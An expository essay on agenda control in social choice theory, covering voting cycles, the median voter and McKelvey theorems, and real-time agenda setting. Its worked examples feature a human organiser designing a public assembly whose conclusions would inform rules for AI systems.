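# Agenda control in collective decisions, and whether a deliberation can be designed neutrally

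## What an agenda is, and what a neutral one would be

Agenda control is the power to influence a group's decision by settling what the group decides about, and how. A committee, parliament or citizens' assembly considers only particular questions and options, takes them in some order, and keeps an existing policy if it adopts nothing. Together these make up the agenda, and the person or body that decides any part of it is the agenda setter. Most of the theory comes from social choice, the mathematical study of how individual preferences can combine into one collective decision. Work in that field has shown that an agenda setter can sometimes change the outcome even when every member votes freely and the votes are counted correctly.

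Suppose an organiser is preparing a norm-setting assembly, meaning any organised body or consultation of members of the public whose conclusions are supposed to inform rules for AI systems. She has a few weekends and a long list of possible topics, and she must decide whether to ask about animals, such as whether an AI system that advises a farmer should give any weight to the welfare of the livestock. If she includes the question, the members will hear evidence and may well recommend something on a matter that some of them had never thought about. If she leaves it out, the assembly will probably recommend nothing on animals, and AI developers will continue doing whatever they do now. Her choice might make no difference, because the members might have raised the topic themselves, or might have heard the evidence and preferred no change, but she cannot know that beforehand. She also cannot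 avoid choosing, since letting the members choose is itself a decision about the agenda.

### The parts of an agenda

The organiser chooses the questions the group will answer. She could ask "Should AI systems take account of animal welfare?" or "Whose interests should AI systems take into account?" With the broader question, the group will discuss animals only if somebody mentions them.

The options are the answers members can choose from. There might be three: no rule on animals; a mild rule, under which an AI system mentions welfare problems when they bear on a user's request; and a strict rule, under which it declines to help with practices that cause animals serious suffering. If the organiser never lists the strict rule, nobody can vote for it, however many members would have liked it.

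Grouping determines which questions or options are put to a single vote. It can change the result, as an example adapted from the political scientist Nicholas Miller's *Complexities of Majority Voting* (2015) shows. An assembly of three is considering a rule on animals and a rule on future people. The first member wants both rules. The second wants only the animal rule and the third wants only the rule on future people, but each of them would rather have neither rule than have both. If they vote on the rules separately, each passes by two to one. If the organiser offers the two rules as a package against nothing, the package fails by two to one, even though nobody's preferences have changed.

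Order is the sequence in which members consider the questions and options. Its effect does not depend on members being tired or inattentive, as the three-voter case below shows.

The default, also called the status quo, is the policy that remains in force if no proposal passes. Miller points out that "doing nothing" is almost always a possible outcome even though no one proposes it, so a single proposal already gives a group two options. In the organiser's case, the default is presumably that each developer does as it sees fit, but she could change that, for example by circulating a draft rule that stands unless the members strike it out. The choice of default matters most when change requires more than a bare majority. Suppose 60 of 100 members favour the mild rule, 40 favour no rule, and changing the default takes a two-thirds vote. The 60 are too few to adopt the mild rule if the default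 is no rule, but the rule stays if it is already the default, because the 40 are too few to remove it.

### Three voters and three options

Order matters most clearly when majority preferences form a cycle. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* credits the Marquis de Condorcet's 1785 essay with the observation that majority preferences can be intransitive, meaning that a majority may prefer X to Y and a majority may prefer Y to Z without a majority preferring X to Z.

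Three members of the assembly, Ines, Tom and Ruth, are enough to produce a majority cycle. Ines ranks the strict rule first, the mild rule second and no rule last. Tom prefers the mild rule, then no rule, then the strict rule. Ruth prefers no rule, but would choose a strict rule over a mild one because she expects each developer to interpret a mild rule differently. Each ranking is coherent, but Ines and Ruth prefer strict to mild, Ines and Tom prefer mild to none, and Tom and Ruth prefer none to strict, so every option loses to another by two votes to one.

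Now let the assembly vote on the options in pairs, with the winner of the first vote meeting the option left over.

- Strict against mild: strict wins, and then loses to no rule.
- Mild against no rule: mild wins, and then loses to the strict rule.
- No rule against strict: no rule wins, and then loses to the mild rule.

In a three-way cycle, whichever option the organiser holds back until the end wins, because the winner of the opening vote between the other two is always the one that the held-back option beats. Miller shows that with four or more options in the cycle, a late place is still an advantage but no longer guarantees a win.

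The members would have no way of noticing the cycle. Three options make three pairs, but the procedure takes only two votes, so the members never vote on the pair that would reveal it. They see two clear majorities and an apparently straightforward winner.

### When the order makes no difference

A Condorcet winner is an option that beats every other option in a one-to-one majority vote. If one exists, the order of these votes does not affect the outcome, because the Condorcet winner wins whenever it enters and wins every vote after that. With four or more options, an option can be the Condorcet winner even if it is nobody's first choice.

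How often there is no Condorcet winner depends on how one assumes people rank the options. Miller reports that if every ranking is equally likely, three voters choosing among three options have no Condorcet winner in 12 of 216 possible cases, or about 5.6 per cent. For a very large group, the figure is about 8.8 per cent with three options, about half with 11 and about 85 per cent with 50. Random rankings are close to a worst case, since real opinions have some structure. Researchers have found very few clear cycles in practice, but this is only mildly reassuring because elections and polls rarely collect the full rankings needed to detect a cycle.

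Cycles cannot occur when preferences are single-peaked. This means the options can be arranged on one line so that, on either side of their favourite, each person likes options less the further they are from it. Suppose Ruth drops her worry about vagueness and ranks no rule first, the mild rule second and the strict rule last. All three members now judge the options by strictness alone, and the mild rule beats each of the others by two to one.

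The economist Duncan Black (1948), in *On the Rationale of Group Decision-Making*, proved the general result, now known as the median voter theorem. With an odd number of voters and single-peaked preferences, the favourite of the median voter is the Condorcet winner. The argument is short. Take any option stricter than the median voter's favourite. The median voter votes against it, and so does everyone whose own favourite is at the median or on the laxer side, which already makes a majority. The same reasoning in reverse disposes of any laxer option. (With an even number of voters there may be no Condorcet winner, but at least one option is unbeaten.)

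The theorem shows that the order of votes does not affect the outcome, but the choice of proposals still can. Black took the proposals as given: "We do not inquire into the genesis of the motions." If the organiser lists only the strict rule and no rule, then Ines, Tom and the new Ruth will choose no rule, and the mild rule, which is the first or second choice of all three, never gets a vote. The result also depends on pairwise voting. Many continental European parliaments vote on complete bills one at a time and stop at the first that wins a majority. Miller notes that a Condorcet winner can lose under this procedure if members do not look ahead.

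The theorem also requires the options to lie on a single line. The original Ruth broke the pattern because she cared about clarity as well as strictness, so for her the options differed along a second dimension. A dimension is one respect in which options differ and on which people hold preferences. With two or more dimensions, there may be no Condorcet winner, and the political scientist Richard McKelvey showed how far an agenda setter can then move the outcome.

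### Voting with an eye to the next vote

So far the members have voted sincerely, meaning that at each step they vote for the option they like better, without looking ahead. Sophisticated members vote by considering where each result will lead in later votes. One can work out how they will vote by starting from the last vote and reasoning backwards.

With the original cycle of preferences, members vote first between the strict and mild rules, then between the winner and no rule. If the strict rule wins the first vote, it will lose to no rule in the second, but if the mild rule wins the first, it will also win the second. A member who looks ahead therefore treats the first vote as a choice between no rule and the mild rule. Ines's first choice is the strict rule, but she now votes against it because if it won the first vote, the result would be no rule, the outcome she likes least. Tom also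 votes for the mild rule, and it wins. The same reasoning gives the following results for the other orders.

| Order of votes | Result if all vote sincerely | Result if all are sophisticated |
|---|---|---|
| Strict against mild, winner against no rule | No rule | Mild rule |
| Mild against no rule, winner against strict | Strict rule | No rule |
| No rule against strict, winner against mild | Mild rule | Strict rule |

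Under sophisticated voting, the option introduced last is at a disadvantage, and the option that can beat it wins. The organiser's choice of order still settles the result in every row, but to get the result she wants, she needs to know which kind of voters she has.

Miller's example is a federal bill of the 1950s to give American states money for education. Representative Adam Clayton Powell proposed an amendment denying the money to states with segregated schools. On Miller's account of the preferences, Northern Democrats and Republicans passed the amendment, and Southern Democrats and Republicans then defeated the amended bill, leaving the default of no aid in place. Northern Democrats could have saved the aid by voting down an amendment they agreed with, though that would have been hard to explain to their own voters. Sophisticated voting also requires members to know one another's preferences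 well enough to predict later votes. Members of Congress often do, but strangers who meet for a few weekends may not, at least at first, which is some reason to think the sincere column is the better guide to a public assembly.

### Neutral rules and neutral designs

In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that the difficulty is not limited to pairwise majority voting. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) sets out his conditions. The procedure must yield a group ranking, with ties allowed but no cycles, whatever rankings the individual members hold. It must place X above Y whenever everyone does. It must have no dictator, meaning a member whose strict preferences always become the group's. It must also satisfy independence of irrelevant alternatives, which means that members' opinions of a third option must not affect how the group ranks X against Y. With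 three or more options, no procedure meets all these conditions. Independence is the condition closest to the organiser's problem, since it would stop the group's choice between a mild rule and no rule from depending on opinions about a strict one. However, it compares different sets of opinions about a fixed list of options, so it does not cover adding or removing options. Pairwise majority voting satisfies independence but can produce cycles. Arrow later defended the ban on cycles by arguing that a group's choice should not depend on the path it took to get there.

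This difficulty does not arise with only two options. May (1952), in *A Set of Independent Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Simple Majority Decision*, showed that simple majority rule is the only rule that satisfies a short list of reasonable conditions, which Miller restates as four. The result does not depend on who cast which vote (anonymity). The rule treats both options alike, so reversing every vote reverses the result (neutrality). Any change of vote breaks a tie. Extra support never hurts an option. A tie-break in favour of the status quo violates neutrality, and so does a two-thirds threshold for change.

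Neutrality in May's sense is a property of a voting rule, and it does not carry over from single votes to a whole agenda. Ines, Tom and Ruth took each vote by simple majority between two options, which meets May's condition, but the sequence favoured whichever option came last.

People who dispute an assembly's agenda are usually concerned with outcome neutrality, which is the sense of neutrality used below. A design is outcome-neutral if any other acceptable design would have produced the same result. An organiser can act in good faith and still choose a design that is not outcome-neutral. Outcome neutrality also depends on the members' preferences and on which designs count as acceptable. If preferences are single-peaked and the acceptable designs differ only in the order of pairwise votes, all of them are outcome-neutral, because the mild rule wins in any order. If Ruth goes back to her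 original ranking, none of them is. Even with single-peaked preferences, outcome neutrality fails if the acceptable designs include one that omits the mild rule or one that never raises animals.

The result of this test therefore depends largely on which designs count as acceptable. The fewer designs a person accepts, the easier the test is to pass, and someone who accepts only one will find it trivially neutral. An organiser who thinks leaving animals out is indefensible will accept different designs from a colleague who thinks including them is indefensible.

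## How the order of votes can lead to almost any outcome

By choosing the order of votes, the organiser could get Ines, Tom and Ruth to adopt any of the three rules. Each rule was somebody's first choice, though, so she could not bring about an outcome all three disliked. This limit no longer holds when she may propose anything and the proposals differ in two or more dimensions. In the 1970s Richard McKelvey proved that a series of majority votes can then almost always lead from any starting policy to any other, including one that every voter likes less than the starting policy.

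### Options as points

The proof uses the spatial model of voting, which represents each possible policy as a point and each dimension of policy as an axis. Suppose the assembly must settle how strict a rule AI systems should follow on animals and how strict a rule they should follow on future people. With the first on the horizontal axis and the second on the vertical axis, each combination of the two rules is a point on a plane. Each member has an ideal point, the combination she would pick if the decision were hers alone.

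In the simplest version, members have Euclidean preferences, meaning that each member prefers whichever of two policies is closer to her ideal point in straight-line distance and is indifferent if the two are equally close. Anyone who knows all the ideal points can therefore work out how the group would vote on any pair of policies.

This assumption is demanding because it requires that one unit of strictness on animals matter as much to each member as one unit on future people, and that what she wants on one question not depend on what the group decides on the other. It rules out, for example, a member who thinks developers can manage only one strict rule and does not much mind which. McKelvey later showed that the result holds without this assumption.

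### When no proposal can beat a policy

On a single axis, the median voter's favourite beats every other option. The counterpart on a map is a median line, which has no more than half of the ideal points on either side. Miller (2014) notes in *The Spatial Model of Social Choice and Voting* that with an odd number of voters there is exactly one median line in each direction.

A policy can be unbeaten only if every median line passes through it. If a median line misses policy X, then X loses to Y, the point on that line closest to X. Every member whose ideal point is on the line or beyond it is closer to Y than to X. Because the number of members is odd, fewer than half have ideal points on X's side of the line, so the others are a majority and Y beats X.

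Conversely, if every median line passes through X, then X is a Condorcet winner. For any rival Z, the line through X perpendicular to the line from X to Z is a median line, so fewer than half of the members are on Z's side of it. Everyone else is nearer to X, so X beats Z. *Limits on Agenda Control in Spatial Voting Games* (Feld, Grofman and Miller, 1989) credits the result to Plott in 1967, to Davis, DeGroot and Hinich in 1972, and to a later paper by Hoyer and Mayer.

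Median lines rarely all meet at one point. If no two members share an ideal point, the lines do so only under Plott's symmetry condition. This requires one member's ideal point to be at X and the other members to form pairs who want to move the policy from X in exactly opposite directions. In an assembly of three, this happens only if all three ideal points are on one line, which reduces the problem to a single dimension again. If one member shifts even slightly off the line, there is no unbeaten policy.

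*Conditions for Voting Equilibria in Continuous Voter Distributions* (McKelvey, Ordeshook and Ungar, 1980) extended Plott's theorem to an electorate so large that it can be treated as a continuous spread of opinion. Even with that many voters, a policy is unbeaten only if, for any range of directions, as many voters want to move policy in a direction within that range as within the opposite one.

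The condition is easier to meet when members share ideal points. Miller notes that if several members have their ideal point at X, then for X to be unbeaten it is enough that fewer than half of all members lie on each side of every line through X. This may matter in a real assembly, where many people could want exactly the existing default. Suppose 40 of 101 members do. If the other 61 are scattered evenly around the default, no change can win 51 votes, so the default is unbeaten. But if all 61 want stricter rules on both questions, some small step towards strictness will beat it, however much they disagree about how strict the rules should be.

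### Three votes that leave everyone worse off

The assembly of three now has ideal points that form an equilateral triangle. Member A's is (0, 0), B's is (10, 0) and C's is (5, 8.66), where the first number is strictness on animals and the second is strictness on future people. Zero on each scale is what A wants, so a negative number means a rule laxer than A would like. The default is the centre of the triangle, (5, 2.89), which looks like the obvious compromise because it is about 5.8 units from each member.

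The organiser can still get a majority to replace the default. She draws the line through A's and B's ideal points and reflects the default across it, to (5, −2.89). A and B are each as far from this point as from the default, so they are indifferent between the two. If she moves the proposal very slightly towards the line, both slightly prefer it to the default and vote for it. C is now much further from the policy and loses by two to one. The organiser then does the same with the line through B and C, and finally with the line through A and C. The table leaves out the slight moves towards the lines.

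| Policy in force | Who voted for it | Distance from A | Distance from B | Distance from C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default (5, 2.89) | | 5.8 | 5.8 | 5.8 |
| (5, −2.89) | A and B | 5.8 | 5.8 | 11.5 |
| (15, 2.89) | B and C | 15.3 | 5.8 | 11.5 |
| (−5, 14.43) | A and C | 15.3 | 20.8 | 11.5 |

The assembly ends with a rule on animals that is laxer than any member wants and a rule on future people that is stricter than any member wants. Every member is at least roughly twice as far from her ideal point as she was at the start. All the members would vote for the old default if somebody could propose it again.

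This is possible because the result of a majority vote depends on how many people prefer a change, not on how much it matters to them. Suppose each proposal stops 0.1 units short of the mirror image. In every vote, the two members of the majority get between 0.05 and 0.1 units closer to their ideal points. The loser's distance from their ideal point grows from 5.8 to 11.4 in the first vote (C), from 5.7 to 15.1 in the second (A) and from 5.6 to 20.6 in the third (B). Each member wins two votes and loses one, and the loss is far larger than the two gains combined.

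An organiser would have little reason to want that last policy, but she might well want B's favourite, (10, 0). If she puts it directly against the default, it loses, because A and C are each 10 units from it and only 5.8 from the default. But if she first gets A and B to adopt the proposal near (5, −2.89), C is more than 11 units from the policy in force and prefers B's favourite, which is 10 units away. B and C then vote it through. After two votes, each with a clear majority, the assembly has adopted a policy it would have rejected at the outset. The majorities are genuine, but they are not evidence that the group prefers the final policy to the original one.

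### McKelvey's theorem

McKelvey (1976), in *Intransitivities in multidimensional voting models and some implications for agenda control*, proved the general result for Euclidean preferences. If there are at least two dimensions and no unbeaten policy, then for any two policies X and Y, a finite series of proposals leads from X to Y, each beating the one before it by majority vote. Another such series leads from Y back to X, so every pair of policies belongs to some majority cycle.

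Miller's sketch of the reasoning is easiest to follow in the triangle. The organiser can always move the policy further from the centre by reflecting it across a side that has both the policy and the centre on its inner side. This increases the square of the policy's distance from the centre by four times the product of the policy's and the centre's distances from that side. The centre is 2.89 from each side. A policy's distances from the three sides, counted as negative when it is on the outer side, always add up to the triangle's height of 8.66. At least one of them must therefore be 2.89 or more, so a well-chosen reflection adds at least 33 to the squared distance, minus the small amount she gives up to win the votes.

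She can repeat this until the policy in force is so remote that all three members prefer Y to it, whatever Y is, and then propose Y. For larger groups, three suitable median lines take the place of the triangle's sides.

A voting cycle can involve only some of the options. Ines, Tom and Ruth go round in a circle among three rules, but all of them might agree that some fourth rule is worse than any of these. The group could then at least say that its choice should come from the three. McKelvey's result shows that this remedy fails with continuous options in two dimensions because, as Feld and colleagues explain, any cycle almost always includes every point on the map.

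*General Conditions for Global Intransitivities in Formal Voting Models* (McKelvey, 1979) drops the Euclidean assumption. It requires only that members' preferences be continuous, so that a tiny change in policy never causes a sudden jump in how much someone likes it, and that no two members' preferences coincide locally. Under these conditions, a majority path connects almost any two points, and it can end at Pareto-dominated options, meaning options for which some alternative is better for at least one member and worse for none. The theorem as stated does not cover the assembly with 40 members who all want the default, because it rules out coinciding preferences.

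McKelvey's 1979 result also extends beyond simple majority voting to any strong simple game, which is a voting rule under which exactly one camp can decide however the members split into two. Weighted voting with no possible ties is an example. A two-thirds rule does not qualify, because when 60 members face 40, neither camp can impose a new policy.

Miller distinguishes McKelvey's result from that of Schofield (1978), *Instability of Simple Dynamic Games*, though writers often merge the two into a single "chaos theorem". Schofield's result concerns policies that slide continuously across the map instead of jumping. In the triangle, A and B will together slide the default down to the line between them. They stop there because moving further down hurts both, and moving along the line helps one at the other's expense. In two dimensions, Miller explains, sliding essentially confines the policy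 to the region where no change would please everybody, which here is the triangle. The final policy in the table is well outside the triangle, and the organiser could reach it only by jumping across median lines. Feld and colleagues note that policies may not be confined in this way with more dimensions.

### What the theorem assumes

McKelvey recognised most of the limitations of his result, according to Feld and colleagues, but did not explore them.

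For the theorem to apply, the votes must be binding and come one after another, with each winner replacing the policy in force. The default must be in the first vote and no later one. In the example, a last vote against the default would restore it. Many public consultations do not work like this. If an organiser collects members' opinions on twenty statements and passes them to a developer, no policy is in force for the next vote to replace, so the theorem does not apply directly.

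Members also have to vote sincerely. Feld and colleagues observe that members have no real alternative if the organiser reveals each proposal only after the previous vote, because they cannot know what is coming. B, for example, votes for the second proposal in the table without being able to foresee the third. If the organiser has to publish the whole series in advance, sincere voting becomes a much stronger assumption, and sophisticated members can restrict what she achieves. McKelvey's *A Theory of Optimal Agenda Design* (1981) examines how to construct the best agenda from a finite list of options, again for voters who do not vote strategically.

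The organiser must know fairly precisely what everyone wants. Suppose her first proposal stops 0.1 short of the mirror image, and A wants a rule on future people half a unit stricter than the organiser believed. A will then vote for the default, and the plan fails at the first step. The organiser could leave a larger margin, but then she would have less room to move the policy. An organiser who does not know the participants is unlikely to have this information, though a detailed survey during recruitment would give her some of it.

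Another assumption is that members will vote for tiny improvements. The ideal points of A and B are 10 units apart, so the midpoint is the only policy within 5 units of both. Moving there from the centre of the triangle brings each of them about 0.77 units closer, which is the most they can both gain. If members support a change only when it brings them at least 0.8 units closer, no proposal can beat the default. Feld and Grofman found that when voters ignore very small differences, outcomes settle within a zone in the central part of the map, even if no option is a majority winner. I expect members of an assembly to behave somewhat like this, if only because they can hardly measure their own preferences to a tenth of a unit.

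Finally, the organiser may make as many proposals as she likes, however odd. For the same triangle, Feld and colleagues report that getting from the centre to an outcome a little under 11.5 units away takes at least three votes. They calculate that no single vote can move the policy more than about 5.8 units further from the centre, so an outcome more than about 17.3 units away takes at least four. Every route in the example also passes through a rule on future people that is laxer than anyone wants, and a member might reasonably ask why it was on the ballot. Later work on the yolk, a measure of how far a group is from Plott's symmetry, shows that the number of votes needed can become impractically large.

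### A path exists, but groups need not follow it

McKelvey proved that a path exists, not that a real group left to itself would wander along one or that its decisions are arbitrary. Some political scientists nevertheless concluded that under majority rule "anything can happen". Fiorina and Shepsle (1980), in *Equilibrium, Disequilibrium, and the General Possibility of a Science of Politics*, thought this confused a property of a model with a property of the world. They reported that McKelvey's result did not appear to describe what happened in committee experiments where members had every opportunity to cycle. They also pointed out that decisions can be unstable in one respect and regular in another. For example, a committee's decisions might seem to move at random over the years yet always match the ideal point of whoever was chairing it.

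Their example answers the claim that politics is unpredictable, but its outcome is predictable because the chair gets her way. Fiorina and Shepsle themselves concluded that features other than majority rule are decisive in democratic institutions, and control of the agenda is an obvious candidate. Feld and colleagues are sceptical about how far an agenda setter can go, but they still think the chaos theorems have most practical relevance where a single agent controls the agenda without competition. In a legislature, rivals can usually table their own proposals. An assembly whose organiser writes all the proposals is closer to the case McKelvey had in mind, provided that its votes are binding and taken in sequence.

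## What limits an agenda setter, and what removes the limits

McKelvey's theorem shows that an agenda setter can reach almost any policy through a series of majority votes, but it puts no limit on the number of votes and assumes that members vote without looking ahead. In the 1980s, political scientists studied how much protection a group has when the setter has only a few votes to work with, or when members can anticipate later votes, and their results were mostly reassuring. More recent work has found that one of the main protections disappears if the setter can see the result of each vote before choosing her next proposal.

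### How far one vote can move a policy

The organiser needed only three votes to take the assembly of three well outside the triangle formed by its ideal points. Larger groups are usually harder to move, and the yolk measures how much harder. It is the smallest circle that touches or crosses every median line, and its radius is zero if all the median lines meet at a point. In the triangle, the yolk is the largest circle that fits inside, with a radius of 2.89.

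Feld and colleagues showed that one vote can move a policy at most two yolk radii further from the yolk's centre. This follows from the mirror-image rule that the organiser used in the triangle. Suppose the policy in force is at distance d from the centre and the yolk has radius r. The median line that allows the largest outward move is on the far side of the centre, at most r beyond it. The policy is therefore at most d + r from that line, and its mirror image is at most d + r beyond the line, or d + 2r from the centre. After k votes, the policy can be at most d + 2kr from the centre.

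Suppose the assembly has 101 members instead of three, with ideal points spaced evenly around the circle through A, B and C. The yolk's radius falls from 2.89 to about 0.09, so no vote can move the policy outward by more than about 0.18 units. The organiser would now need more than 80 votes to reach the policy she reached in three. But even with 101 members, the yolk is about as large as it was with three if the members fall into three camps of similar size close to A, B and C. Feld and colleagues expect the yolk to be small relative to the spread of opinion in most real groups.

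The fastest route outward is easy to notice, because each of the longest jumps carries the policy across the map to the other side, and the proposals swing back and forth by growing amounts. A rule that new proposals must stay close to the policy in force would prevent this. Feld and colleagues calculate the effect of a 6-unit limit when the yolk has a radius of 1. A policy 2 units from the centre can still move outward by 2 units in one vote, but a policy at 10 units can move outward by at most 0.58, and one at 30 units by at most 0.2. Their figures imply that each vote adds at most 12 to the square of the distance from the centre, so moving from 10 units to 30 would take at least 67 votes, compared with ten without the rule.

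A setter needs at most two votes to reach any policy closer to the centre than the default, whatever the size of the yolk and whether or not members look ahead. A setter with moderate aims therefore has a good deal of control over which moderate policy the group adopts, and the yolk mainly limits setters with extreme aims.

### When members can see the whole list

Members can look ahead if the organiser must publish her full list of proposals before the first vote. Kenneth Shepsle and Barry Weingast showed in 1984 that she can then reach only options that the default does not cover. Option X covers option Y if a majority prefers X to Y and every option that beats X also beats Y.

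This is no limit with Ines, Tom and Ruth, because no option covers another in a three-way cycle. *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Legislature* (Ali, Bernheim and colleagues, 2023) gives an example with four options, w, x, y and z, where z is the default. The organiser does not vote, and the names of the three members are added here.

| | First choice | Second | Third | Last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
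| Organiser | w | x | y | z |
| Dana | z | w | x | y |
| Emil | x | y | z | w |
| Farah | y | z | w | x |

Majorities prefer y to z, x to y and w to x. If members vote sincerely, the organiser starts from z and proposes y, then x, then w, and each proposal passes. If she publishes that list and members look ahead, the sequence no longer ends at w. Option z beats w, and the only option that beats z, which is y, also beats w, so z covers w.

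The organiser can still get x, her second choice, by publishing the list "x, then y". If members reject x in the first round, y will beat z in the second. If they accept x, x will beat y. The first vote is therefore a choice between x and y, and x wins with the votes of Dana and Emil, even though a majority prefers z to x.

Here y is a threat that gives members a reason to abandon the default. With a published list, the organiser has to put the threat to a vote even after she has got what she wanted. When the default covers an option, any threat that would defeat the default would also defeat that option.

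How strict the limit is again depends on the size of the yolk. Feld and colleagues use a result of McKelvey's to conclude that the outcome can be at most 4r further from the centre than the default. Shepsle and Weingast thought the limit was loose and that a setter could typically get something close to her ideal point. Feld and colleagues reply that Shepsle and Weingast's examples had only three voters, and that with more voters the yolk would usually be smaller and the limit tighter.

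The limit also depends on the type of vote. Shepsle and Weingast studied amendment agendas, in which the winner of each vote meets the next option. Suppose instead that the organiser publishes the list "w, then x, then y" and makes the first option to win a majority final. Continental parliaments that vote on one complete bill at a time use this rule. If members reject w and x, y will beat z, so Dana and Emil, who prefer x to y, would vote for x in the second vote. Dana and Farah, who prefer w to x, therefore vote for w in the first. The organiser gets her favourite in a single vote, even though the members have read the whole list and looked ahead correctly.

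Earlier theory found that strategic voting greatly reduces an agenda setter's power, but it assumed that every agenda is an amendment agenda. *Agendas and the Control of Political Outcomes*, a 1987 article in the American Political Science Review, points out that many agendas in Congress are of other types. It shows that a setter who can use any type allowed by common parliamentary practice has more influence, even when members vote strategically.

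### When the default comes last

Anglo-American parliamentary procedure normally puts the default in the final vote, so the option that survives the earlier votes must beat the default directly to be adopted. This holds for both sincere and sophisticated members, because nobody has a reason to vote strategically in a final vote. Under this rule, the organiser could not have led the assembly of three to B's favourite.

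The organiser now gains nothing from a long series of proposals. She can do no better than make a take-it-or-leave-it offer of the option she likes most among those that beat the default. Thomas Romer and Howard Rosenthal analysed this situation in 1978, and she still has considerable power in it.

Suppose the assembly is choosing how strict the rule on animals should be, from 0 to 10. The median member prefers 5, and the organiser wants 10. The median member will accept any proposal closer to 5 than the default is, so the organiser can get a rule accepted that is almost as far above 5 as the default is below it.

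| Default | Strictest proposal that passes | Median member's distance from her favourite, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | None | 0, 0 |
| 4 | Just under 6 | 1, almost 1 |
| 2 | Just under 8 | 3, almost 3 |
| 0 | Just under 10 | 5, almost 5 |

The worse the default is for the median member, the more the organiser gets. The median member gains almost nothing in any row. She votes for a rule of nearly 10 because the only alternative is no rule at all, which is slightly further from what she wants. If the default were 7, the organiser could not improve on it, because the organiser wants a stricter rule and a majority wants a laxer one.

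An organiser may have more power in an assembly about new technology, because the default may be that no rule exists. If most members want a moderate rule on animals, an organiser who puts one strict draft to a yes-or-no vote has more power than she would if developers already followed a mild rule. She loses that power if members can propose amendments, because by Black's theorem the median member's preferred rule, 5, beats any other. An organiser who wants a weaker rule than the members do can also use a yes-or-no vote on a single draft. If she prefers 3 and the default is 0, she proposes 3, and the members accept it because it is closer to 5 than 0 is.

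Voting on the default last protects the group only if no further votes on the matter follow. Ali and colleagues point out that a legislature can pass one bill after another on the same subject before the policy takes effect. Even if each bill has to beat the default, the previous bill has set that default, so the setter can again make a series of proposals.

### Choosing each proposal after the last vote

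A setter who publishes her list of proposals in advance must follow it, but real procedures often let her choose proposals as she goes. The organiser of an assembly, for example, might draft Sunday's proposals after seeing Saturday's votes. Ali and colleagues call this real-time agenda control. Their model has a known number of rounds. In each round, the setter proposes one option against the policy in force. The winner becomes the policy in force for the next round, and the winner of the last round is final. Members look ahead, and they know the setter will propose whatever suits her at each stage because she cannot commit to a plan.

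Without a published amendment list, the agenda setter can respond to votes, but she can no longer make threats that she would not want to carry out, so it was not obvious that she would benefit. With the four options above and three rounds, she gets w, which she could not get with a published list. The table shows where the process ends for each policy in force and number of rounds remaining.

| Policy in force | One round left | Two rounds left | Three rounds left |
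|---|---|---|---|
| z | y | x | w |
| y | x | w | w |
| x | w | w | w |
| w | w | w | w |

In the last round, the organiser proposes the option she likes most among those that beat the policy in force. This gives the first column of results. When two rounds are left and z is in force, she proposes y. If y passes, the last round will move the policy from y to x, and if it fails, from z to y. A majority prefers x to y, so y passes and the result is x. With three rounds left and z in force, she proposes y again. If it passes, the process will end at w, and if it fails, at x. Dana and Farah prefer w to x, so y passes. They then pass x in the second round and w in the third.

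Dana votes for y in the first round, although it is her last choice, because she would otherwise end up with x, and she prefers w to x. Farah votes for x in the second round for the same reason, although x is her last choice.

The rankings in the earlier table also show that Dana, Emil and Farah all prefer z, the default, to w. Yet they replace z with w, even though they understand the procedure perfectly and know what the organiser will do. They cannot keep z because Emil and Farah would both vote for y over it in the last round. Dana and Farah would be better off if they could agree to reject every proposal. But Farah would want to break the agreement in the last round to get y, her favourite, and Dana, who likes y least, knows this.

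The organiser succeeds here because she chooses proposals in real time and can stop once w is in force. A published list might still have required her to carry out her threat to propose y, which would have beaten w.

Ali and colleagues call a problem manipulable if, for every option other than the setter's favourite, there is another that both she and a majority prefer to it. With finitely many options and no indifference between them, the setter gets her favourite from every possible default, given enough rounds, if and only if the problem is manipulable. One round fewer than the number of options is then always enough. If policies are continuous, manipulability lets her get as close to her favourite as she likes, given enough rounds and a mild condition on how voters break ties.

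Whether a setter can manipulate a decision depends on her own preferences as well as the members'. Take the original cycle of Ines, Tom and Ruth, with no rule as the default. An organiser who likes the strict rule best, then the mild rule, then no rule can get the strict rule by proposing the mild rule first and the strict one second. An organiser who likes the strict rule best but prefers no rule to the mild one cannot get it this way, because only the mild rule beats no rule. She could get the strict rule by binding herself to a list with the strict rule first and the mild rule second, since members would then accept the strict rule to avoid the mild one. If she did not bind herself, members would reject the strict rule, knowing that she would never propose the mild one afterwards. Ali and colleagues give a similar example in which the setter would do better by binding herself than by staying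 flexible.

Under real-time control, the setter no longer needs to know whether members look ahead. In the four-option example, proposing y, then x, then w works whether they do or not, and Ali and colleagues show that this holds generally when either all members look ahead or none do. They leave open what happens when some members look ahead only partly or when a group contains both kinds, which is probably usual in a public assembly.

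When the setter chooses in real time, the outcome is also the same whether a successful proposal ends the process or becomes the new policy in force, provided the same rule applies to all the options available to her at that point.

### Adding a question to gain control

How often real problems are manipulable depends mainly on the number of dimensions. With one dimension, the setter cannot improve on any policy between the median member's favourite and her own, because any move towards her favourite loses. With two, a problem is never manipulable if the setter's ideal point lies outside the area enclosed by the members' ideal points. With three or more, Ali and colleagues prove that problems are almost always manipulable when people have Euclidean preferences.

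The proof uses the fact that a small sideways step barely changes the policy's distance from the organiser's favourite. If the policy in force is 10 units from her favourite, a step of 0.1 at right angles to the direction she wants to go leaves it 10.0005 units away. With three dimensions, all such sideways steps together form a plane, and on a plane there is almost always some direction in which a majority would like to move. The organiser proposes a small step in that direction, tilted towards her favourite just enough that both she and the majority gain. With only two dimensions, the sideways steps form a line, and if the policy in force is already at the median of the voters' preferred positions along that line, no majority wants to move it either way.

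This gives a setter a reason to add questions. Suppose an assembly is deciding how strict the rules on animals and on future people should be, and the organiser wants both to be stricter than any member does. With only these two questions, she cannot be sure of getting her way. She adds a third, such as how often developers must report on their systems, even though she already wants the default on reporting. The combined problem is now almost certainly manipulable, and given enough rounds she gets her favourite outcome on all three questions. Because the reporting rule ends up unchanged, a reader of the assembly's conclusions would have no reason to suspect that the reporting question affected the other two.

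An organiser might also add the same question because members asked for it or because it matters to the public. The agenda would look the same whatever the motive, and the theorem does not take motive into account.

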